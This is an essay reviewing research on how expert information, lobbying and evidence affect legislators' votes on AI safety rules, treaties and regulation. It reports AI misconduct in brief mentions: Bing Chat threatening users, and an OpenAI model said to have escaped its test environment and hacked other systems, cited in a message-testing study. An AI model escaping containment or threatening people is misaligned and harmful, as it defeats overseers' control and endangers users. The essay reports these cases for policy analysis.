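Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, showed that an expert can use private information to steer a vote so that every voter does worse on average than they would have without the advice.

Suppose three legislators vote by majority on whether to drop a safety test for AI systems. Two of their districts would gain 1 each from dropping it, and the third would lose 5. Each district is equally likely to be the one that loses, and only a lobbyist who wants the test dropped knows which it is. Without advice, each legislator expects (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1 and votes no. If the lobbyist truthfully names the losing district, the other two legislators vote yes and the proposal passes. This happens whichever district would lose, so the lobbyist's truthful advice leaves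 each legislator worse off by 1 on average.

An advocate of strict rules could use the same method to pass a rule that does more harm than good. The method works only if the advocate can assemble a different majority for each message. Requiring all three legislators to agree would stop it in this example, because the legislator from the losing district would refuse. The danger is therefore greater inside a chamber that decides by majority than among separate veto players. In *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, Schnakenberg considered changes to a chamber's rules that might prevent such manipulation while keeping the benefits of expert advice.

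A second model helps explain whom lobbyists approach. Schnakenberg argued in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (2017) that if access to legislators is costly, interest groups prefer to give information to allies, who then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Awad and Minaudier point out in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (2025) that even policymakers with little procedural power can be very valuable to an interest group if they can influence key colleagues.

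Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to visit their allies, but mainly to help them work harder on an issue. In Schnakenberg's theory, the visits are meant to change other legislators' votes. Researchers can't distinguish the two theories from records of lobbyists' meetings. They would need to see whether the allies' colleagues changed their positions afterwards. Schnakenberg also found that informational lobbying makes legislators worse off on average.

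An ally who only repeats a lobbyist's claim adds little. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a lobbyist who expects the claim to reach a wavering legislator has the same reason to exaggerate to the ally as to the legislator. An ally is more useful if they check the evidence or would lose colleagues' trust by passing on a false claim.

### Voters, donors and party leaders

If legislators vote to avoid losing political support, they should follow opinion in their districts closely and change their positions little when lobbyists give them information. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) compares the views of interest groups, members of Congress and their constituents on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. American law doesn't require groups to report which legislators they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred the contacts from campaign contributions by the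 groups' lobbyists.

Serlin and You found that conservative groups tended to lobby legislators from more conservative districts. The association was modest. When voters' views on an issue were one standard deviation further to the right, the groups lobbying their legislator were about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative. Lobbying had only small effects on votes, and it moved legislators slightly towards their districts' opinions. Serlin and You also cite a survey in which congressional staff ranked constituents' opinions and messages among the most important influences on the advice they give.

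These results support the claim that voters constrain legislators, but they count against the cruder idea that interest groups buy votes. A group that was buying votes would have little reason to pay legislators who already agreed with it. But small average effects can still decide close votes. Matter and Roberti studied two decades of votes in the House of Representatives and linked narrowly passed bills to well-timed campaign contributions. They concluded that moneyed interests have "remarkably effective control over the passage of contested bills". The timing of the contributions is better evidence for this than a surplus of narrow victories, which could also arise because party leaders often wait to hold a vote until they have just enough supporters.

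Both studies use evidence from American politics in general. Many voters may not yet have firm views on AI, which would leave legislators freer to follow the evidence. Legislators lose some of that freedom as voters take sides, and political spending by AI companies can make supporting a rule politically riskier even where voters are indifferent.

Serlin and You note that legislators often misjudge opinion in their own districts. Polling that shows constituents support AI rules could therefore change a legislator's vote without changing the legislator's estimate of the danger. Such polling lowers *k*, and it may be the only information that matters to a legislator who already accepts the technical case.

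Party discipline can also keep legislators from changing their votes after information has convinced them. Suppose a governing party has 60 of 100 seats and its leaders oppose an AI safety bill that all 40 opposition members support. A briefing convinces 15 members of the governing party. The bill would pass 55 to 45 in a free vote, but it fails 60 to 40 if the 15 follow their leaders. Convincing the leaders would change the result, even if most of their members had never read the evidence.

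The pressure is especially strong where losing a vote of confidence can bring down a government. Bennedsen and Feldmann (2002), in *Lobbying and Legislative Organization*, argued that informational lobbying works by changing which coalitions can form behind a policy. New coalitions are hard to form when a government must stay united to survive, so lobbyists have less reason to brief ordinary members and more reason to reach ministers before the party takes a position.

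### Evidence that legislators don't have to take on trust

The limit on cheap talk doesn't apply to evidence that legislators can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with 1981 models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

In models of this kind, withholding information can backfire. Suppose legislators know that every developer has tested its system for danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and could publish the result. If legislators assume an average of 5 for developers who stay silent, every developer with a lower score gains by publishing. The silent developers then average 7.5, so those between 5 and 7.5 publish too, and this continues until only the developers of the most dangerous systems stay silent. This works even if legislators don't trust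 developers' word. However, legislators must know that each developer has a result, so a developer could avoid this pressure to publish by not testing or by keeping its tests secret.

Checkable evidence can also mislead. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda 2006) studies a biased expert whose listener can verify each argument but can't tell how many exist. If an AI system passes ten safety tests and fails ten, a firm can show legislators only the passes and an advocate can show them only the failures, without either lying. An evaluator can partly address this by fixing the list of tests in advance and promising to publish every result. Wolitzky explains that being able to commit to a disclosure policy makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk does. But a biased evaluator could still choose tests that were likely to give the desired answer.

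Costly messages are another way round the limit. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) built on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks on how visibly giving up money can make more communication possible. A company that delays a profitable product over a safety problem gives up revenue, which it would be less likely to do if the problem were trivial. But the cost is informative only if the speaker would not have paid it when the danger was low. If a wealthy lobby would fund the same campaign whatever the evidence, its spending shows how much it wants to win, not how serious the danger is.

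Testimony against the speaker's interests is persuasive for a similar reason. If a developer that stands to lose from rules says they are necessary, legislators can't dismiss the claim as the usual industry position. They still have to ask whether the rules would hurt that developer, because a warning may advertise how powerful its product is, and a costly testing requirement may burden smaller competitors more.

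Even a heavily biased expert can sometimes make a credible comparison. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied experts who want the same thing whatever the facts are. In an example based on their work, a seller has two products and says which is better. The seller gains equally from either sale, so has no reason to lie, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An advocate who wanted two AI bills equally could likewise raise the chance of passing one by saying honestly which would work better. An advocate with a favourite would be less believable. Chung and Harbaugh tested this kind of game in the laboratory and found that when people knew an expert favoured one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to choose neither.

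This reply largely answers the claim that legislators must ignore interested parties, but it applies much less to a legislator whose vote depends on *k*. A published test can convince a senator that an AI system is dangerous, but it won't protect them from a primary challenger or a party leader who opposes the rule. Hard evidence changes the vote only if it moves the senator's estimate past the higher threshold, or if it also convinces voters and party leaders.

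### Where information should still change votes

If interests decide, briefings should have visible effects in only a few situations. Allies should respond, because they have less reason to discount the advice and give up little by acting on it. Opponents should hardly change their positions, even if they knew little beforehand.

Information should also have larger effects on bills that few voters, donors or party leaders care about. A technical amendment on how companies report AI incidents might pass because of a good briefing, while equally good evidence fails to win votes for a bill on who is liable for AI harms. If a bill becomes a public dispute between the parties, legislators who privately accept the evidence should go back to voting with their party.

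If the interest view is right, a trusted endorser's change of position should change more votes than another report with the same facts. A researcher could test this by giving similar legislators identical evidence from different sources, or by telling only some of them that a group they trust now supports the rule. If a briefing raised legislators' estimates of the danger but didn't change their votes, that would fit the interest view, although it could also mean that the new estimates were still below the level at which they would change their votes.

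The view would be hard to defend if well-informed campaigns regularly won over opponents on prominent bills while public opinion, party instructions and endorsements stayed the same. Researchers have to record those conditions before the vote, because afterwards almost any legislator who changed sides can seem to have had an interest in doing so.

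## The view that more information can make agreement harder

Accurate information can also lose votes for an AI safety rule. It may make AI look too valuable to restrict, or show that a government would lose out under a treaty or that a rule would hardly work. Opponents can respond to any amount of evidence by asking for more.

### Why evidence of danger can encourage a race

Suppose a test shows that an AI system can break into well-defended computer networks. One legislator may conclude that such systems need strict rules, and another that their country must have them before a rival does. A legislator who worries about rivals accepts a rule only if

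*p* × *H* × *a* > *c* + *q* × *V*

where *V* is the value of staying ahead and *q* is how much the rule adds to the chance of falling behind. In the table, the rule itself costs 10 and averts 30 per cent of a harm of 1,000, as before. A new report on AI capabilities raises the legislator's estimate of the danger from 5 to 6 per cent, but also raises the value of the lead from 200 to 500.

| Situation | What the rule saves | Full cost | Vote |
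|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report, *q* = 2% | 15 | 14 | yes |
| After the report, *q* = 2% | 18 | 20 | no |
| After the report, *q* = 1% | 18 | 15 | yes |
| After the report, with a treaty that binds the rival equally, *q* = 0 | 18 | 10 | yes |

The report turns the legislator against a domestic law, even though they now think AI is more dangerous. They would still accept a treaty if it were hard to cheat on. If the lead is worth 500, they would reject a treaty that raised the chance of losing it by more than 1.6 percentage points.

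Biden administration officials seem to have reasoned similarly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, after ChatGPT's release some of them began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Many people in Washington policy circles believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. But the government had announced broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so alarm about ChatGPT can't explain how that policy began.

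Politicians also use the race as an argument against domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons could say the same, so such statements don't show that evidence about AI changed anyone's mind.

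One reply is that most proposed rules would barely slow American companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, and that the United States starts with about ten times China's computing power. These are a blogger's rough figures, and they measure lost ground rather than *q*. But if they are about right, *q* should be small for these rules, and telling legislators so could win back some of the votes lost because of capability evidence.

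Security officials may also object to what safety cooperation would reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint safety research can improve a rival's systems or expose sensitive information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test for whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks. A developer could also use the test to train the system to carry them out. RAND therefore prefers cooperation on subjects such as incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification may also be safe enough. A veto player who learns these details may support a narrower agreement than one who has only heard that safety research benefits everyone.

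### How the public reacts to race and capability messages

Public opinion affects how politically risky it is to support a rule. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found that Americans who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, after controlling for sex, education and age. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who knew more about AI's capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. If learning about AI mainly made people want to win a race, the best-informed people should be the least keen on regulation.

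*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same link between knowledge and support for regulation in a survey of seven countries, including the United States and China. The survey also asked people to choose between sets of rules with randomly varied features. They tended to prefer rules that put safety before innovation, and international rules to national ones. Many people apparently want their country to lead and also want rules. But the links with knowledge are only correlations, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

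Voters also seem willing to give up some of the lead. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll, found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. Poll respondents give up nothing by choosing safety, and their answers may change once a company or a president tells them that a particular bill would help China.

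Few experiments have randomly assigned people messages about an AI race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report, gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. The messages had little effect, except that one cut support for investment in military AI by 27 per cent. In a smaller test, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being a president who had just heard of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The scenario may have raised the estimates, but the sample was tiny and the test measured predictions, not support. Neither result suggests that race messages turn the public against rules, but the evidence is far too limited to rule it out.

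There is better evidence that good news about AI weakens support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which people who read a positive message about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about it and felt no more at risk themselves, though they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. A legislator who tries an impressive system might well react the same way, even at a demonstration meant to alarm them.

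Messages about danger also differ in their effects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups that recorded their reactions as they listened. The story began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much the hacking incident contributed.

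The wording of a proposal also affects support for it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 59 to 78 per cent support for federal oversight across eight questions. National-security testing of the most capable models was the least popular version overall, but 65 per cent of Republicans supported it, compared with 56 per cent of Democrats. Talk of rivals and security may therefore increase Republican support for some rules, even if it also makes Republicans keener to race.

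### What happens when everyone knows who would gain

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people find it easier to agree on general, lasting rules when they can't predict how those rules will affect them personally. They called this the veil of uncertainty. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to negotiations between states.

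Suppose two countries consider a joint limit on frontier AI. Each would gain safety worth 10, but the country that would have pulled ahead without the limit would lose 16. If each thinks it has an even chance of being that country, each expects to gain 10 − 8 = 2, and both accept. Then a detailed study finds that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of pulling ahead. That country now expects to lose 4.4 and refuses, while the other expects to gain 8.4. Their combined expected gain is still 4, so the weaker country could save the deal by offering compensation worth between 4.4 and 8.4.

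States find it harder to arrange compensation when they are unsure how well each would do without an agreement. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* models states that may differ in this respect. Ambitious cooperation requires the other states to compensate the vulnerable ones. In this model, uncertainty prevents deep cooperation because a state that isn't vulnerable can claim to be, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it.

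The two arguments concern different kinds of ignorance. The veil helps when nobody knows who will benefit, whereas bluffing is a problem when each state knows only its own position. Better information about present capabilities makes bluffing harder, and it weakens the veil only if it also lets states predict who will be ahead while the treaty is in force. In the example, the leading country refuses only if its chance of pulling ahead exceeds 62.5 per cent. AI forecasts may rarely be that reliable over ten years, but they could be over one or two, so the veil should help long agreements more than short ones.

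### When negotiators misjudge their own legislature

Iida (1993) added uncertainty to Putnam's two-level game in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* and found that the effect of uncertainty depends on which side is uninformed. If only the foreign government lacks information, domestic constraints don't make ratification difficult, because a negotiator who knows what the legislature wants has no reason to sign an agreement it would reject. If information at home is incomplete, ratification can fail.

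In the earlier example of two countries, only rules between 4 and 5 could pass in both. A negotiator who believes the limit at home is 7 when it is 5 may sign at 6 and lose the vote. A briefing during the talks can cause the same failure if it makes the legislature warier of rules and moves its limit from 5 to 3. A negotiator who doesn't hear of the change in time may still sign at 4.5, and the treaty will fail.

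The negotiator needs to know what the legislators would accept, but asking them doesn't always help. Iida (1996) found that polls before negotiations can lead domestic players to vote strategically, which makes the constraints on the negotiator worse. Suppose treaty terms are placed on a numerical scale, and a legislature prefers 4 but would accept up to 5. It has a reason to say 4 is its limit. If the partner would accept nothing below 4.5, the talks then collapse, although both sides would have approved a treaty between 4.5 and 5.

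A government may also respond to a hostile legislature by keeping it out of the decision. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, studied when negotiators choose to give a domestic agent a veto. When the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will not grant a veto to an agent with very different aims. An American president can sometimes use an executive agreement instead of a treaty, so a briefing that moved senators far from the president's position could lead the president to bypass them.

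### When the evidence shows that a rule works badly

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous may still learn that a proposed rule does little about it. A study might find that the rule from the earlier examples averts only 10 per cent of the harm, not 30. If the probability of harm is 5 per cent, the rule then saves 5 and costs 10, and a legislator who supported it should change sides. The rule would be worth its cost only if the probability of harm were above 10 per cent.

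The value of a treaty also depends on whether others comply. Suppose a treaty costs 10 and averts 30 per cent of the harm if the rival complies but only 10 per cent if it cheats. At a 5 per cent probability of harm, the treaty is worth its cost only if the rival is more likely than not to comply. A senator who vaguely trusts inspectors might think compliance is 80 per cent likely and vote yes. After a detailed briefing on how to hide a data centre, the senator might lower that estimate to 40 per cent and vote no. Doubts about verification also contributed to the US Senate's rejection of a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

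A legislator who rejects an ineffective rule has made a good decision, so these examples are arguments against weak rules rather than against informing legislators. Advocates can use the same findings to improve the rule. The greater danger is that legislators treat an early failure as permanent. A study of today's inspection methods may be a poor guide to what inspectors could do after several years of research.

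### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a search engine as from an AI model, restricting the model prevents little harm. They also wanted a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions.

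Some supporters of this approach want governments to act without waiting, by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Some also favour deciding in advance which findings would trigger which rules. Legislators with very different estimates of the danger could accept such a plan, because those who think the findings will never appear wouldn't expect the rules to take effect.

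Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat system produced threats against users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers if the record could later hurt them in court. Past experience is also a poor guide to unprecedented disasters. The Challenger space shuttle, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded.

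Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The dangers in all of these cases turned out to be real, so the cases show that the tactic exists but not how often a demand for evidence has prevented a bad rule.

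Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems (such as a ban on some use), and process rules, which govern how developers go about it (such as a duty to report incidents). They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to require reporting now. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier systems, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

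A simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose a legislator thinks the probability of harm is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent. A ban costs 10 and prevents 20 per cent of a harm of 1,000, so its expected benefit is 2 if the probability is 1 per cent and 18 if it is 9 per cent. The average benefit is 10, which equals the cost. A legislator who knew the true probability would pass the ban only at 9 per cent, and so would gain 8 half the time, or 4 on average. A reporting law that quickly revealed the true probability would be worth passing if it cost less than 4. Waiting without such a law gains nothing if companies keep the evidence to themselves. Waiting can also make the ban not worth its cost, because if half the harm happened before the evidence arrived, the expected benefit would be only 9 even at the higher probability.

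Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's milestones are so vague that nobody could tell when governments had met them, which would let an opponent keep asking for more. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had company ties not disclosed in the article. Those ties are a good reason to check the authors' claims, but they don't refute the argument. Both sides want more testing and reporting, and they differ mainly on whether the law should require them and how much evidence should come before stricter rules.

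A legislator who asks for more evidence is more credible if they would also require companies to produce it. Opponents of reporting laws worry that the reported information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair answer, but it also means that opponents who expect the evidence to be persuasive have a good reason to block its collection.

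### Whether advocates should hold information back

If evidence can backfire, advocates may be tempted to describe AI's dangers without mentioning its military value, or to leave out a study showing that their preferred rule works badly. Legislators who discover the omission will trust the next briefing less. If they already know of the study, leaving it out can backfire, just as a developer's silence about its tests can.

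If advocates stay silent, legislators will still learn about AI from companies and defence agencies, which have their own reasons to stress its benefits. Suppose that, in the race example, the legislator hears from companies how powerful the new systems are but never sees the evidence of danger. The legislator's value for the lead still rises to 500, but their estimate of the probability of harm stays at 5 per cent. The rule then saves 15 against a full cost of 20, so the legislator is further from accepting it than if they had seen the whole report. Instead of staying silent, advocates would do better to add evidence on how little the rule would slow the country down, or on how a treaty could bind its rival.

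There are good reasons to keep some technical details secret. A legislator needs to know that an AI system can help someone attack a power grid, but doesn't need to know how. Governments could also agree on a treaty's general terms before commissioning forecasts of who would gain from it. That would preserve some of the veil of uncertainty without deceiving anyone, as long as the countries' companies and intelligence agencies had not already made such forecasts.

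## What field experiments show about politicians and evidence

A field experiment tests whether information changes politicians' positions by choosing at random which politicians receive it in the course of their normal work. On average, the groups are then alike in everything else, so if their support for a bill later differs, the information is probably the reason. Simply comparing well-informed politicians with the rest wouldn't isolate that effect, because the two groups may also differ in party, district or ambition.

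Two sets of experiments in American state legislatures come closest to testing whether briefings win support, and their results seem to conflict. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that policy information raised cosponsorship 60 per cent above the baseline rate. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no effect in any of four experiments in which lobbyists supplied the information.

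### Briefings from a caucus staffer

Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives the fullest account of the first experiment. In 2015 he worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. He prepared one-page reports on 16 real bills, each covering the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law. He then picked four of the bills at random for each of 76 legislators. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he took 74 of them through their reports in person, telling them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

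Each legislator received briefings on some bills and not others, which left 304 briefed pairs of legislator and bill to compare with 912 unbriefed pairs. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 13.5 per cent of the briefed pairs and 8.1 per cent of the unbriefed pairs. After adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) of 1.6 to 8.4. This effect amounts to one extra cosponsorship for every 20 bills explained, or about one for every five meetings, since each meeting covered four bills.

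Legislators probably learned something from the content of the briefings and weren't only reminded that the bills existed. A reminder should have made little difference to bills that reached the floor, since everyone would hear of those anyway, but the effect was almost the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2 points).

One bill had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Among legislators who had not heard about the error from Zelizer, 78 per cent cosponsored the bill and 93 per cent voted for it. Those he had briefed were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The other bills could not show whether briefings increased votes against a bill, because ten never reached the floor and five passed without a "no" vote. The result depends on one bill that he singled out afterwards and on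 roughly 20 briefed legislators. The drop in votes is about 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in such an estimate), just below the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. Still, it suggests that legislators were weighing what they heard, and that an honest briefing on a badly drafted AI bill could reduce support for it.

The legislators who responded to briefings seem to have been those already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured how often each legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Briefings made little difference to those who had seldom done so. Among those with an average record, 10.7 per cent cosponsored a bill after a briefing, compared with 5.1 per cent without one, and the gap was wider among those who had cosponsored more often. However, the pattern is statistically significant only when the record comes from the same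 session, and the briefings could have affected that record. Records from the previous session, which exclude new members, show a pattern in the same direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

This roughly matches the interest view's prediction, since allies moved and opponents mostly didn't. But counting cosponsors can miss a change of mind. Suppose a legislator signs once their enthusiasm for a bill reaches 10, and a briefing adds 2 to everyone's. A legislator at 9 now signs, while one at 3 moves up to 5 and still doesn't sign. The second legislator has learned just as much and might now accept a weaker version of the bill.

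Veterans' bills in this legislature were also an unusually good subject for a briefing. The legislature was part-time and had few staff, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Some years earlier, it had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 per cent of veterans' bills in the committee's last assembly and 4.7 per cent in the next. Other changes may have contributed to this drop, but a briefing should add the most where legislators have lost their usual source of advice.

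### The same facts from lobbyists

In 2016 Camp and colleagues ran another experiment in the same house, with 16 new veterans' bills and two messengers. They randomly assigned 29 legislators to a briefing from the caucus staffer from the year before, 24 to a briefing from a citizen advocate, and 28 to no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. Both messengers gave the same information in person, again on four randomly chosen bills per legislator.

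The other three experiments took place in a Northeastern state with a well-paid, year-round legislature. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's in-house lobbyist wrote to legislators about two education items in the state budget. In 2018, the president of a trade association of colleges emailed them about student aid. Since budget items don't have cosponsors, Camp and colleagues counted tweets of support.

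| Experiment | Messenger | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, cosponsorship | caucus staffer | 8.1% | 13.5% | 5.0 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| 2016, cosponsorship | caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| 2016, cosponsorship | citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| 2016, tweets | college lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
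| 2017, tweets | college lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| 2018, tweets | trade association president | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | no tweets to analyse |

Camp and colleagues call the staffer's briefings influential and suggest that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates. This would fit the theory of cheap talk.

The evidence for a difference between the staffer and the advocate is weaker than the raw figures suggest. The staffer's 10-point advantage in 2016 was partly luck, because the random draw gave him more than his share of two popular bills. His adjusted effect is 4 points, with an interval that includes zero. The gap between him and the advocate is 5.2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 13 if the two estimates are independent. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018) to a later article re-estimated both effects for legislators who shared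 offices, allowing for briefings to spread between officemates. The staffer's effect was 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) and the advocate's was 0.7 (standard error 3.6), a smaller gap. The comparison also involves only one staffer and one advocate, so it can't separate the effects of their jobs from those of their personalities.

The Northeastern experiments can't isolate the messenger's effect either, because almost everything else changed too. Legislators received an email or letter instead of a visit, and they could show support only by tweeting. The fact sheets carried the college's logo and argued for spending that would benefit colleges. In 2018, dozens of colleges were also lobbying on student aid, so legislators in the comparison group may well have heard similar arguments.

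These three experiments also had little statistical power, meaning they were unlikely to detect a real effect. Public endorsements were very rare. In 2017, for example, there were five with the information and seven without it. If the fact sheet had raised support by 60 per cent, as the 2015 briefings did, the increase would have been about 2 percentage points, which is still inside the interval. The 2018 result is even weaker evidence, because if 3 per cent of legislators had been willing to tweet, a group of 96 would still have produced no tweets about one time in twenty.

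Camp and colleagues designed the study to detect larger effects, such as the one Grose and colleagues reported in *Social Lobbying* (2022). In that experiment, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alan Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

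Effects are also likely to be small in general because legislators constantly hear from lobbyists, party leaders, reporters and voters, and can't respond strongly to all of them. Camp and colleagues also point out that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely written, and that expertise may matter more while legislators are still drafting. The four experiments are good evidence that a lobbyist with a fact sheet can't recruit many public supporters late in a session, but much weaker evidence that distrust of lobbyists is the reason.

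### How far a briefing spreads

Most legislators in the Southern house shared a suite with one or two colleagues of their choice. Their assistants sat together in a common room, and Zelizer said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that "the whole life of the office takes place" there. Because he had assigned the briefings at random, it was also random which unbriefed legislators had an officemate who had been briefed on a given bill.

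In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer combined the 2015 and 2016 data to see whether support spread. A legislator's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9), and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6). When both had a briefing, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the separate effects. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) wrote that for every ten legislators whom a report convinces, eight officemates follow. In the Niskanen Center interview he gave a lower figure, about 60 per cent.

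Neither figure is very secure. In Zelizer's supplement, the estimated effect of an officemate's briefing is 0.0 in the first experiment (standard error 1.9) and 6.4 in the second (standard error 3.0). The headline figure averages these two years' results.

The timing at least makes sense. Zelizer gave legislators the reports between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen. Direct effects appeared from around week eight, and effects on officemates began to appear in weeks ten to twelve. The spread was concentrated on bills that reached the floor, at 8.6 points compared with 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently look to a colleague when they are about to vote. A campaign that measured its effect a week after a briefing could therefore miss much of it, and a campaign whose bill was stuck in committee might get no help from this spread.

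Officemates tended to be friends from the same party and similar districts, so support that spreads between them may never reach an opponent. Zelizer found more promising results in a third experiment, in which a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills. Discussion increased cosponsorship, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Without discussion, legislators were less likely to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor was as close to them ideologically as one from their own. Discussion almost eliminated this difference. The experiment randomised bills instead of individual legislators, which makes its estimates less precise, but it is the best evidence here that discussing a bill can win support across party lines.

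Christian Fong's study of Congress measures real votes, though it has no random assignment. As he explained to the Niskanen Center, he looked at members who joined a committee mid-session and so gained expertise while little else was changing. Colleagues who usually cosponsored such a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. This is a small change among hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed with the member 73 per cent of the time, so there was limited room for agreement to grow.

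### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

An experiment with mayors who can adopt a policy alone tests the effect of information more cleanly than one with legislators who can only sign a bill. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, whose convention brought together 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized towns. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials of these letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 per cent, and handed out a short policy brief.

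About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which towns had received an invitation phoned local officials to ask whether their towns used reminders. In the comparison group, 31.7 per cent did. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95 per cent confidence interval only just includes zero. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the researchers.

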